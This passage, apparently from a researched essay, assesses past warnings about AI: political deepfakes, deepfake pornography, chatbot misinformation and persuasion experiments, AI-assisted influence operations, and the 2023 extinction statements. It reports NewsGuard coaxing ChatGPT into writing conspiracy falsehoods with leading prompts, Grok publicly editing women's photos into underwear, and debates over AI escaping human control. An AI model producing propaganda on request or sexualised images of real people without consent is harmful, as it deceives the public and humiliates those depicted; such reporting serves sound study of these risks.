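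In May 2019 a video of Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, gave Brandom's argument some support. Somebody had slowed the footage so that she seemed to slur her words, and it drew more than 2.2 million views in 48 hours on one Facebook page, where commenters called her drunk. The video was a cheap fake, meaning deceptive media made without AI. YouTube deleted it, while Facebook labelled it false and slowed its spread. Adam Schiff told the hearing that it was not a deepfake but used it as a preview of what deepfakes might do, though it was at least as good evidence that forgers did not need them.

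A month before the 2020 vote, NPR's *Where Are The Deepfakes In This Presidential Election?* (2020) reported that the predicted deepfakes had not arrived because simpler deceptions worked well enough. Hany Farid, who studies visual misinformation at Berkeley, compared a deepfake to a bazooka and an edited clip to a slingshot, and said "it turns out the slingshot works". One misleading clip used only conventional editing to make Joe Biden seem to greet a Florida crowd as Minnesotans. A fake profile spreading a smear about Biden's son did use an AI-generated face, but the face played a small part in the affair. Two campaigns openly used deepfake video to warn American voters about deepfakes.

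A deepfake could have gone undetected, since the best program in a contest Facebook ran that year missed more than a third of the fakes in its test. But a forgery has to reach many voters to change an election, and the candidate it shows would have a strong reason to expose it.

Some of those who had raised the alarm suggested afterwards that it had deterred forgers by convincing them that they would be caught. The timing weakens that explanation. Propagandists were already ignoring deepfakes when Brandom wrote, before Texas or California had acted and before the platforms wrote their rules. Neither Facebook nor Twitter appears to have used those rules during the campaign. Only Facebook's filter was in place early enough to have been a deterrent. Georgetown University's CSET, a centre that studies security and technology, gave other reasons for skilled groups to avoid deepfakes, including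 the time it takes to train a model and the risk that someone will trace the video to its maker. Those reasons would have applied without any public warning.

### Whether a deepfake deceives better than a headline

The fear of political deepfakes rested on the idea that people believe what they see. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, tested this in the autumn of 2020 on a nationally representative sample of 5,724 Americans. They worked with a professional actor and companies in the industry to make deepfakes of Elizabeth Warren, a candidate in that year's Democratic primaries, in an invented scandal. Participants scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed of real news. Some feeds also included the scandal as video, audio, text or an acted skit, while others included an ordinary attack advertisement or only the real news.

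The video deceived 42% of those who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%, according to *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, a summary from WashU, Lucas's university. The video also did not lower people's opinion of Warren significantly more than the other fakes or the attack advertisement did. Deception in general was still a concern, since every version fooled about two in five people, but these results explain why a propagandist in 2020 would choose text over video.

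In a second task, the same people sorted eight news videos into real and fake. Only 21% recognized a deepfake of Hillary Clinton making a mild point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89% recognized one of Trump announcing his resignation. People were less likely to believe the more sensational forgeries, which suggests that a faked video of a candidate taking a bribe might be harder to pass off as real.

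By contrast, a later experiment found that deepfake videos substantially hurt politicians' reputations, while text alone did not. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) tested fakes suggesting scandals over sex, corruption or prejudice on 2,085 people. Dan used several scandals, whereas Barari and colleagues compared media using one well-known politician, so their result may not hold for every candidate. The claim that video is no more powerful than other media is therefore less certain than it seemed in 2020.

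### The liar's dividend

Chesney and Citron's other prediction seemed to come true sooner. In late 2018 Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, had been out of sight for months when his government released a video of him giving a New Year's address. He looked odd, and a Gabonese politician and many people on social media declared the video a deepfake. A week later soldiers attempted a coup and cited the video as proof that something was wrong with him. Forensic analysts found no sign of manipulation, and the government later said that Bongo had had a stroke. Henry Ajder of Deeptrace told MIT Technology Review that the "more tangible threat" at that point was people invoking deepfakes "to make the real appear fake".

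In Gabon, people rejected a real video, but they were the president's opponents, and nobody escaped a scandal by it. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether politicians can escape a scandal by falsely claiming that the story is fake. They ran five survey experiments on 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant either read about or watched footage of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party and all no longer in office, had said something offensive or embarrassing. The researchers then randomly assigned the politician's response. In four of the experiments, this was either silence or one of two false claims that the story was fake. The politician stressed how hard it is to know what is true in one claim and blamed political opponents in the other.

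Two of the experiments compared text with video. The figures show how much each claim raised support for the politician compared with silence. They are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. Political psychologists usually call 0.1 a small effect and 0.2 a medium one.

| False claim | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell what is true | 0.19 | 0.24 | No significant effect | No significant effect |
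| Opponents are behind it | 0.15 | 0.21 | No significant effect | 0.14 |

In the 2021 experiment, 44% of those who read about the scandal with no response from the politician said they would not support the politician. That fell to between 32% and 34% among those who read either false claim, and the gain extended beyond the politician's own party. Lying evidently helps a politician when the scandal is reported in writing but mostly not when it is shown on video, even though the liar's dividend began as a worry about video.

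It is less clear that the lie works because people have heard of fake news and deepfakes. In another of the experiments, 2,996 people read about a scandal followed by the politician's apology, a plain denial or a claim that nobody can tell what is true. That claim earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology and 0.06 more than the plain denial, though the second difference could easily be chance. Politicians have long denied scandals, and the researchers concede that today's liars may gain no more than earlier ones did. Claiming misinformation also did not reduce trust in the media compared with staying silent.

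People can doubt real footage even when no politician has called it fake. When Barari and colleagues asked people to pick out the fakes, half of Republicans but only 20% of Democrats accepted real footage of Obama hinting to Russia's president at a deal after the election. The task may have made participants more suspicious than they would be at home. In an experiment with the Peele video, described on the political science site Good Authority, viewers who saw the fake Obama without the explanation were no more likely to believe that Obama had insulted Trump, but they were more often unsure whether what they had seen was real.

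### The women in the videos

*The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, September 2019) reported that Deeptrace had found 14,678 deepfake videos online, nearly twice as many as the previous December. Of these, 96% were pornographic. Nine websites devoted to pornographic deepfakes hosted 13,254 of the videos and mainstream pornography sites hosted another 802, which leaves about 620 of every other kind, including parodies. The four largest dedicated sites with available figures had more than 134 million views. Ajder told IEEE Spectrum that the team had found no pornographic deepfakes of men (*World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*).

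Deeptrace's often-repeated 96% figure is good evidence that there was a great deal of deepfake pornography, but weak evidence that there was little political deception. Deeptrace found its videos mostly by searching for the word "deepfake" and by going through sites and channels that specialised in deepfakes. Somebody trying to pass off a forged video of a senator as real would not label it a deepfake, so the count could easily have missed it. The reviews of the 2020 campaign are a better source on political deception.

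Ajder and colleagues reported that 99% of the women in the pornographic videos were entertainers, but they identified people by matching names in video titles against a database of well-known people. This method would miss women who were not well known, such as a student whose former boyfriend had made a video of her.

At the June hearing Danielle Citron described the case of Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist who writes about corruption and the persecution of religious minorities. In April 2018 a deepfake sex video of Ayyub spread to millions of phones, she believed. People sent her rape threats and circulated her home address, and she more or less had to go offline. An app called DeepNude, launched on June 23, 2019, offered to "strip" a photograph of a clothed woman in 30 seconds and charged $50 to remove a large watermark. It did not work on men. It had 95,464 active users that month. A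 critical article drew so many visitors that the website crashed within a day, much as coverage of GPT-2 had set people talking about how to misuse it. DeepNude's makers withdrew the app, but other people repackaged it and kept distributing it.

The warning was wrong about the 2020 election. Whether it was merely early depends on the election deepfakes that began to appear in 2023. It also focused on the wrong victims in 2019. The two harms are hard to compare, but deepfakes were already humiliating hundreds of women in front of a very large audience, and they had not swung an election. Tech Times quoted Ajder's complaint that "a lot of people are forgetting" about the harm to women.

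That verdict fits the headlines and Adam Schiff's speech much better than it fits some of the people who gave warnings. Citron told the committee about Ayyub before she discussed elections, and Brandom wrote that the real damage was "happening in pornography, not politics". Deepfakes had begun as pornography, so politicians and editors could already see who the victims were, but they were more interested in themselves.

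The United States did not make it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or AI-generated, until the Take It Down Act of May 2025. Since 19 May 2026 the Act has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. It covers threats to publish them, but not making them. In Britain, creating such an image of an adult without consent has been an offence since early 2026. Making them has meanwhile become far easier. In 2019 one service that Deeptrace examined required 250 photographs of the victim and two days of processing. In January 2026 users of the social network X were posting a single photograph of a woman and asking its chatbot, Grok, to put her in a bikini or underwear, and Grok often did so in a public reply. Regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations that month.

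## Chatbots and fears of mass misinformation

On 15 November 2022 Meta released a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model for scientists. Meta said it could summarise academic papers, solve maths problems and write encyclopaedia articles, according to Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch*. It could also make things up in the same academic style. Snoswell and Burgess (2022), in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, called the results "alarmingly plausible nonsense". Meta took the demonstration down within three days. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, who had mocked OpenAI's caution over GPT-2, complained about the public reaction.

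Closing the demonstration protected curious students from false answers, but it did much less to stop anyone who wanted to mass-produce fake research, because, as Snoswell and Burgess noted, the code was still available to everybody. These are separate dangers, but after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, people often called both "misinformation". One warning was that propagandists and cranks would use chatbots to mass-produce falsehoods, and the other was that chatbots would mislead their own users with no propagandist involved.

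### Asking a chatbot to lie

In January 2023 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tried to get ChatGPT to write propaganda. *The Next Great Misinformation Superspreader* (Brewster, Arvanitis and Sadeghi, 2023) reports that ChatGPT, given leading prompts, produced the falsehood for 80 of 100 false stories from the company's catalogue of 1,131, although some took as many as five attempts. Asked to describe the Parkland school shooting in the voice of the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones, ChatGPT wrote that the media and the government had hired "crisis actors" to play grieving relatives. Its article on ivermectin as a cure for COVID-19 cited a study that NewsGuard could not find. It refused to write in Donald Trump's voice that Barack Obama was born in Kenya.

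This kind of test shows what someone determined to produce misinformation can get from ChatGPT. Brewster and colleagues stated that they were not measuring what an ordinary user would encounter, so 80% is not an error rate. They also did not test whether anyone would read the results, or how much work ChatGPT would save a propagandist who can already write such text unaided. The report's title warned of toxic misinformation "at unprecedented scale", although the test could not measure scale.

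NewsGuard repeated the test with OpenAI's next model, GPT-4, and got 100 falsehoods out of 100, according to News Literacy Matters. A more capable model is better at following instructions, including an instruction to imitate Alex Jones, so it could produce more falsehoods on this test even while becoming less likely to mislead someone who asked an honest question. A month after the first test, NewsGuard also began selling a service to AI developers, citing the 80 falsehoods as a reason they needed it.

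### Supply, demand and attention

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, who study communication and the psychology of belief, thought the fear of mass misinformation from chatbots was overblown. In their 2023 paper *Misinformation reloaded?*, they divided the fear into claims about the quantity, quality and personalisation of misinformation and answered each one.

On quantity, they argued that the internet already offers more misinformation than people want, usually for free. The average user sees very little of it, while a small group of strong partisans and people with low trust in institutions seeks it out. Using chatbots to write more of it does not increase the number of people who want it or the time anyone has to read it.

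On quality, they pointed out that forgers have had Photoshop for decades and often don't bother to make their work look professional. AI can also improve reliable journalism, which has a far larger audience. They estimated that misinformation would have to improve 20 to 100 times as much as reliable news to offset the gains from better journalism. Suppose 98 of every 100 articles people read are reliable and 2 are false. If AI makes the reliable articles 1% more appealing, people read about one more of them. The false articles would have to become 49% more appealing for people to read one more of those too.

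On personalisation, they replied that the expensive part of targeting someone is reaching them, which a chatbot does not make cheaper. Tailored political advertisements have small effects at best, partly because people ignore them.

The argument about quantity is convincing as long as people choose what they read and the propagandist wants them to read everything. The calculation about quality is less reassuring than it looks, because a liar may need only one story to reach the right few thousand people, and that would hardly change the overall balance. Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledged that most of their evidence came from wealthy democracies. In a footnote, they set aside the possibility of chatbots befriending people and then feeding them falsehoods, calling this "entirely speculative". They did not examine in detail whether chatbots mislead their own users.

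### What propagandists did

The best evidence from a real campaign concerns DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected almost everything the site had published before the BBC and Clemson University exposed it in December 2023. Until that September, its operators had copied articles from sites such as The Gateway Pundit and Russia's RT, changing little except the name of the outlet. From 20 September, they had an OpenAI model rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media with the slant they wanted. They carelessly left the model's own notes at the end of some published articles, including a note that the text "adopts a cynical tone when discussing the US government".

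After the switch to AI, DC Weekly's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level, and the site covered a wider range of subjects. That figure leaves out a slow summer that would have exaggerated the increase. Wack and colleagues then showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from before and after the switch. The two sets were about equally persuasive, and readers found the site equally credible. The researchers concede that other things may have changed at DC Weekly at the same time, and they did not measure how many people read the site.

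DC Weekly also shows a gap in the argument that nobody wants more misinformation. Most of its articles probably served to make the site look like a working newspaper, so that a few invented stories about Ukraine would look like journalism. The volume was useful for this even if hardly anyone read most of the articles. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of Congress, repeated one invented story, that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. But people had crafted the invented stories carefully, and the study doesn't show that AI made them more successful.

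AI developers have published many more cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counted over 40 networks disrupted by the company since February 2024, including scams and hacking as well as propaganda. Their members mostly added AI to what they were already doing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) similarly describes people combining AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts. In June 2026 the company described two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, that had targeted American debates about AI (*PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*). In August it announced that it had banned a Russian group promoting a self-described "expert community" in Israel (*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*).

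Catching an influence operation using a chatbot does not show that the operation influenced anyone. OpenAI placed one operation that seemed to echo Chinese influence efforts in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which grades campaigns by how far they spread. The operation had stayed on one platform and shown no sign of reaching a wider audience.

These reports are a poor guide to how common such operations are, because each company sees only its own customers and chooses which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists influence operations among seven kinds of harm. An Associated Press story carried by WDBO quotes the company as saying its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable it had found. The reports also miss any propagandist who runs a model privately, as did OpenAI's monitoring of forums in 2019.

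### Ten minutes with a persuasive machine

Simon, Altay and Mercier had assumed that persuading people is difficult. In December 2025, *Science* and *Nature* published large experiments suggesting that persuasion is easier for a chatbot that can reply to people.

The *Science* paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults. Each participant chatted with one model, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues, and rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. For the *Nature* paper, Hause Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans chat before the 2024 election with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They found similar effects in Canada and Poland.

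*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later tested newer models against skilled human persuaders and followed up with the participants months afterwards.

| Experiments | People | Average shift after the chat, on a 100-point scale | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, US election, 2025 | 2,306 | 2 to 3 points | About a third after one month |
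| Hackenburg and colleagues, British issues, 2025 | 76,977 | 9.4 points | 36% to 42% after one month, for one model |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, British issues, 2026 | 2,782 who took part in the follow-up | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

A shift of two or three points is larger than the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice, which *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts at under one point. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reported that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris in about six minutes. The comparison with advertising is rough, however, because someone who moves from 10 to 14 on a scale of support for Harris will still vote for Trump.

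The chatbots persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information. Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight ways of instructing the models, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Telling a model to use a lot of facts and evidence worked best, raising its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, which supports what Simon, Altay and Mercier had said about personalisation.

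Many of the chatbots' claims were inaccurate. The share of accurate claims from one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was instructed to use information. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 15.9 points, and about 30% of the claims made with that combination were inaccurate. But the inaccuracy does not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive. The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims so quickly.

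The 2026 experiments support this explanation. The newer models beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The debaters then spent another eight hours practising against the AI that had beaten them, and still lost. The gap disappeared only when Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at a debater's speed and length, which reduced its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

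These results came from people who were paid to take part. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that Lin's participants knew the model would try to persuade them and stayed anyway. At home, people can close the chat window, and they also hear opposing arguments. Both of Hackenburg's papers name attention as a major obstacle to using these methods outside experiments, much as Simon, Altay and Mercier had two years earlier.

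A chatbot's effect on an election depends heavily on how many voters give it their attention. If 2% of an electorate spent 15 minutes arguing with a campaign's chatbot, and it moved each of them by 12.9 points, the average across the whole electorate would move by roughly a quarter of a point. If only 1.9 points of the effect lasted until polling day, the average would move by less than 0.04 points. A shift that small could still decide a very close race, but so could other small influences, such as the weather.

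The developer of an assistant that people already consult every week, however, has an audience of hundreds of millions and doesn't need to find one. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power could pass to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. If they do, the danger would be serious. Unlike the danger people described in 2023, it would come from the suppliers of chatbots rather than from strangers flooding the internet, and it would not depend on false statements.

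The warning correctly predicted that propagandists would use AI to mass-produce falsehoods, and DC Weekly switched to AI within ten months of ChatGPT's release. But the warning has so far been wrong about the effects. There is no good evidence that machine-written text has drowned out reliable news or changed what a large public believes, at least in the wealthy democracies where most of the research took place. Nor is there good evidence that cheap, convincing text has deceived people on a large scale, as OpenAI feared in 2019.

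Developers probably did not avert this harm by banning accounts. DC Weekly's operators quickly set up similar sites after they were exposed, and anyone a company banned could use open-weight models instead. A shortage of willing readers better explains why the harm has not occurred. The persuasion experiments are a good reason to keep looking for it, but the warning cannot be called early until the harm occurs.

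### What chatbots tell the people who ask

A chatbot can give people wrong answers without any propagandist's involvement. The largest study of this is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 of these broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and their journalists graded 2,709 answers.

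The EBU (2025) led its announcement with the finding that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue. That figure includes sourcing problems as well as inaccuracies, so it does not mean that 45% of answers were false. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, such as giving no source or citing one that did not support the claim. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%. Google's Gemini raised the average, with a significant issue in 76% of its answers, compared with about 34% for the other three assistants together. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a satirical radio sketch as fact.

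A serious factual error in one of every five answers is still bad. The assistants did best on simple, settled questions, such as how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, and worst on fast-moving stories, which are probably where people are most likely to need help. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll from the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about the World Cup.

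The broadcasters had a stake in the findings because they compete with chatbots for audiences, and the report recommends that regulators consider intervening. They also prompted the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which created another opportunity for sourcing errors. The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether people would have done better with a search engine. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Luettgau and colleagues that made this comparison and found that conversational AI increased political knowledge as effectively as people's own internet searches.

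Chatbots have become more accurate in one set of tests and less accurate in another. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in a round published in February 2025 to 37% in a later round. In NewsGuard's audits, the ten chatbots tested repeated false claims in the news 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% of the time a year later. NewsGuard builds its questions around known falsehoods and includes some prompts from an imaginary user who wants to spread them, so its rates should be higher than the BBC's error rates for ordinary questions.

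In both sets of tests, chatbots had almost stopped declining to answer. In NewsGuard's audits, refusals fell from 31% to zero. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the share of false replies rose from about 26% to 35%. Roughly half of the apparent decline in accuracy therefore came from answering questions they would once have avoided, though a refusal would have been better for users than a false answer.

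Another dispute is over the source of some falsehoods. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated claims from Pravda, a network of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, in a third of their answers to questions about those claims. The network published millions of articles a year but had few human readers, so some researchers concluded that its articles were meant for machines. On this theory, often called "LLM grooming", the articles enter a model's training data or turn up when a chatbot searches the web, and the chatbot repeats their claims.

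Maxim Alyukov and colleagues disagreed in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They tested four chatbots and found that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, often with a caution that the source was disputed. They suggested that chatbots cite these sites mainly when asked about obscure topics that hardly any reliable sources cover, a gap researchers call a data void.

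Much of the difference between a third and 5% comes from the choice of questions, and Alyukov's study was small. The explanations are also compatible, since a network trying to influence chatbots would do well to publish on subjects nobody else had covered. But they imply different remedies. Developers need to keep the network out of their training data and search results if it can sway answers on well-covered subjects, whereas reliable coverage of obscure rumours would help just as much if it succeeds only in data voids. The evidence so far better supports the data-void explanation.

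Users are badly placed to notice these errors. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, whether participants felt that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). BBC research published alongside the broadcasters' study found that just over a third of British adults completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately.

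The warning that chatbots would mislead their own users was correct, and it was not premature, since Galactica was already misleading users before ChatGPT came out. Simon, Altay and Mercier had played down the warning because they saw no clear way for honest users' mistakes to spread and become a significant risk. But mistakes do not have to spread to become one if a great many people each get them directly from a chatbot.

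How much harm this has done is less certain. In a 2025 survey of 48 countries, only about 7% of people used AI assistants for news each week, and developers have since replaced the models the broadcasters tested. If Luettgau and colleagues are right that people learn as much from a chatbot as from searching, the errors are a serious fault in a popular product but have not left its users worse informed.

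## The 2023 extinction warnings and the charge of false alarm

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training bigger models. The first fear it listed was that machines would flood the world with falsehoods. In May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement about human extinction. Critics have since treated the two documents as a failed prediction by AI experts that the world would end.

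### What the signatories agreed to

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose one if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Other AI research could continue under the proposal.

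The letter made its case largely through four questions. Should people let machines fill their information channels with propaganda? Should they automate away all the jobs? Should they develop nonhuman minds that "might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us"? And should they "risk loss of control of our civilization"? By early May it had 27,565 signatures. The signatories included Elon Musk, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Connor Leahy, who as a student in 2019 had decided not to release his copy of GPT-2.

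The letter gives no date or probability for a catastrophe and does not use the word "extinction". The nearest thing to a forecast came nine days later, in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The institute's staff wrote that they assumed artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that rivals the best humans at almost any task, was possible "and sooner than many expected", but added, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this."

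The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is shorter and blunter. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It also gives no date or probability. It concerns what governments should worry about and is not strictly a forecast, so someone who put the risk at 1% could sign it as sincerely as someone who put it at 50%.

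The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) tied the danger to "advanced, future AI systems", and the organisation's director, Dan Hendrycks, said it was "not too early" to prepare. But the exaggeration began with the organisers rather than the press, in the release's own headline, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had agreed that the risk deserved attention alongside nuclear war, which is a weaker claim than saying the two risks were equally large.

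### The case against the warners

In December 2024 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, moderated a panel at the newspaper's DealBook Summit. He said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because people were starting to discount their predictions as "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". His remark concerns how audiences react, and it could be true even if every warning had been reasonable. Other critics make the stronger claim that the warnings were wrong, and they have more evidence for it than the wording of the two documents suggests.

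Those who call the letter a false alarm argue that it implied a near-term danger, even if it left dates unsaid, because nobody would ask an entire industry to stop "immediately" over a danger expected in 2060. Its signatories wanted people to act as though training the next generation of models might be a serious mistake. The laboratories have since trained that generation and several more, and civilisation remains under human control, so on this view the implied forecast was wrong.

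Proposals for regulation contain more specific examples. Regulators often measure a model by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. In 2023 The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, put models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ operations in a class that could pose an existential risk if they were seriously misaligned, meaning that they pursued goals their makers had not intended. It wanted outside audits and strict security for these models, and a commitment to withdraw any that could not be proved "absolutely trustworthy". Meta had already released a model above the lower limit, Llama 2, for anyone to download that summer, and it did not threaten humanity.

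Some warnings are also too vague to be proven wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of the view that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, argues that an AI could start improving itself at almost any point and quickly overpower people, but he has repeatedly declined to say when. That may be honest, since he may not know, but it means that a year without disaster doesn't count against his prediction.

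In July 2026 Joshua Saxe made the charge in a parable that runs from GPT-2 to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Starting with GPT-2 weakens the parable as a case against extinction warnings, because OpenAI held that model back over concerns about spam, fake news and impersonation, and none of its announcements suggested that GPT-2 might kill anyone.

### The search for a failed prediction

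Shortly after Roose's remark, a writer who shares the safety movement's fears asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had since proved false, and no reply contained one. People instead cited The Future Society's threshold, Yudkowsky's refusal to give dates, the GPT-2 affair, and a claim, which the writer could not verify, that the protest group StopAI had once demanded the deletion of every model above 10²³ operations. The critics who had prompted the search by accusing the movement of a long record of failed predictions had not cited any either.

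This was a weak test. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, most of the writer's followers already agreed with the writer, and the writer alone decided which replies counted. A critic with a good example may never have heard about it. The result is better evidence that prominent examples are rare than that none exist.

Critics tend to confuse proposing that a company test its model with predicting that the model will otherwise kill people. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, has parodied this confusion with a villager who sees no wolves, objects to posting a boy to watch for them, and tells everyone to stop crying wolf.

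The distinction is sound, but it doesn't fully answer the charge of false alarm. Anyone who proposes a precaution must think the harm likely enough to justify it, and when the harm is human extinction, a tiny probability is enough. Almost any precaution meets that standard, and almost no amount of time without a disaster can show that it shouldn't have. Critics who find extinction warnings slippery therefore have a point, though the problem comes from the size of the stakes and not necessarily from the people giving the warnings.

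The same writer conceded that the charge would become fair if AI capable of taking power from humanity had not appeared within ten years at most, or by about 2035. This commitment is more useful than anything in the 2023 documents, partly because it concerns a capability, whereas nobody would be left to record that an extinction warning had come true.

Hinton made a similar forecast in 2023, when he expected AI to surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043. Within two years, before that period had begun, critics were already accusing him of crying wolf.

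Sarah Guo, a venture capitalist on Roose's panel, made a broader accusation, that people had once considered everything "from trains to electricity" the end of the world. But the historical fears of trains and electricity were of local harm. Victorian doctors worried that the motion of trains drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers had good reason to fear overhead wires after one electrocuted a lineman in public. The nearest precedent is the Large Hadron Collider, which a man in Hawaii sued to stop in 2008 because he thought it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists at CERN, the laboratory that built it, answered with a detailed argument for its safety, and the leading experts in the relevant fields agreed. With AI, several of the leading experts are raising the alarm themselves, so the collider case is not grounds for dismissing their warnings, though they may still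 be mistaken.

### Doses of a drug

*Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the best-known reply to the charge. In its example, a patient wants to try an experimental drug, and the doctor advises against taking 100 mg because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The same happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. By now the patient thinks the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Each warning was reasonable, and the earlier false alarms did not show that the last warning was wrong.

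Alexander applies this to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers test the largest models for dangerous abilities. Opponents objected that safety advocates had worried about models trained with 10²³ operations, then 10²⁴, and were now worried about 10²⁵. (The bill's threshold was 10²⁶.) Alexander sees these as larger doses. He would be surprised if AI still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists in the year 2500, so he concludes that a dangerous dose exists and the only dispute is over how large it is.

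He also says that repeated false alarms leave a warner's case undamaged only if each step really does bring the threshold closer. Suppose a pundit declares before every election that the Republicans will abolish democracy if they win, and then they win and don't abolish it. Nothing makes the danger grow from one election to the next, so a listener should settle on a fixed chance per term and trust the pundit less after each miss.

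The main question in the dispute is whether AI is more like the drug or the pundit, and Alexander moves through it too fast. It is hard to deny that AI will become more powerful, or that a powerful enough system could do serious damage. But his examples of damage are hacking and terrorism. To get from those to human extinction, he needs further premises, above all that people will lose control of such systems and be unable to regain it. A sceptic can accept that a powerful enough AI would do serious damage and still doubt that any AI, however powerful, would kill everyone.

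With that doubt included, both sides are partly right. Suppose someone starts out 50% confident that AI will never be able to kill everyone, and spreads the other 50% evenly over the next ten generations of models, at 5% each. If the first five generations prove safe, half of the dangerous possibilities are ruled out, and the chance that AI is never lethal rises from 50% to 67%. But the chance that the next generation is the lethal one also rises, from 5% to 6.7%. This person should relax a little about AI in general and worry slightly more about the next release. The figures are invented, and someone who had expected the danger to come early should relax on both counts. Still, the safety of past models does not imply that the next one will be safe.

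### A loss of credibility foreseen

In 2023, when many politicians were starting to take the risk of extinction seriously, one researcher inside the movement warned colleagues that they might have succeeded too soon. If dangerous AI was more than ten years away, as this researcher thought likely, then by 2028 the public would have seen plenty of benefits and some ordinary harms, and the alarm of 2023 would look silly. Politicians who had staked their reputations on it would be embarrassed. This might happen just as the real danger was approaching and the movement most needed people to listen. The researcher advised colleagues to keep saying that nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive, not to gloat over winning the argument, and to stay on good terms with people who worked on AI's present harms, since those people were likely to look right first.

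Another participant replied that AI would keep doing impressive things even if the most dangerous systems were decades away, so people probably wouldn't conclude that the alarm had been unfounded. A third expected the opposite, arguing that people who benefit from a technology and see no disaster become less willing to believe one will happen.

### September 2026

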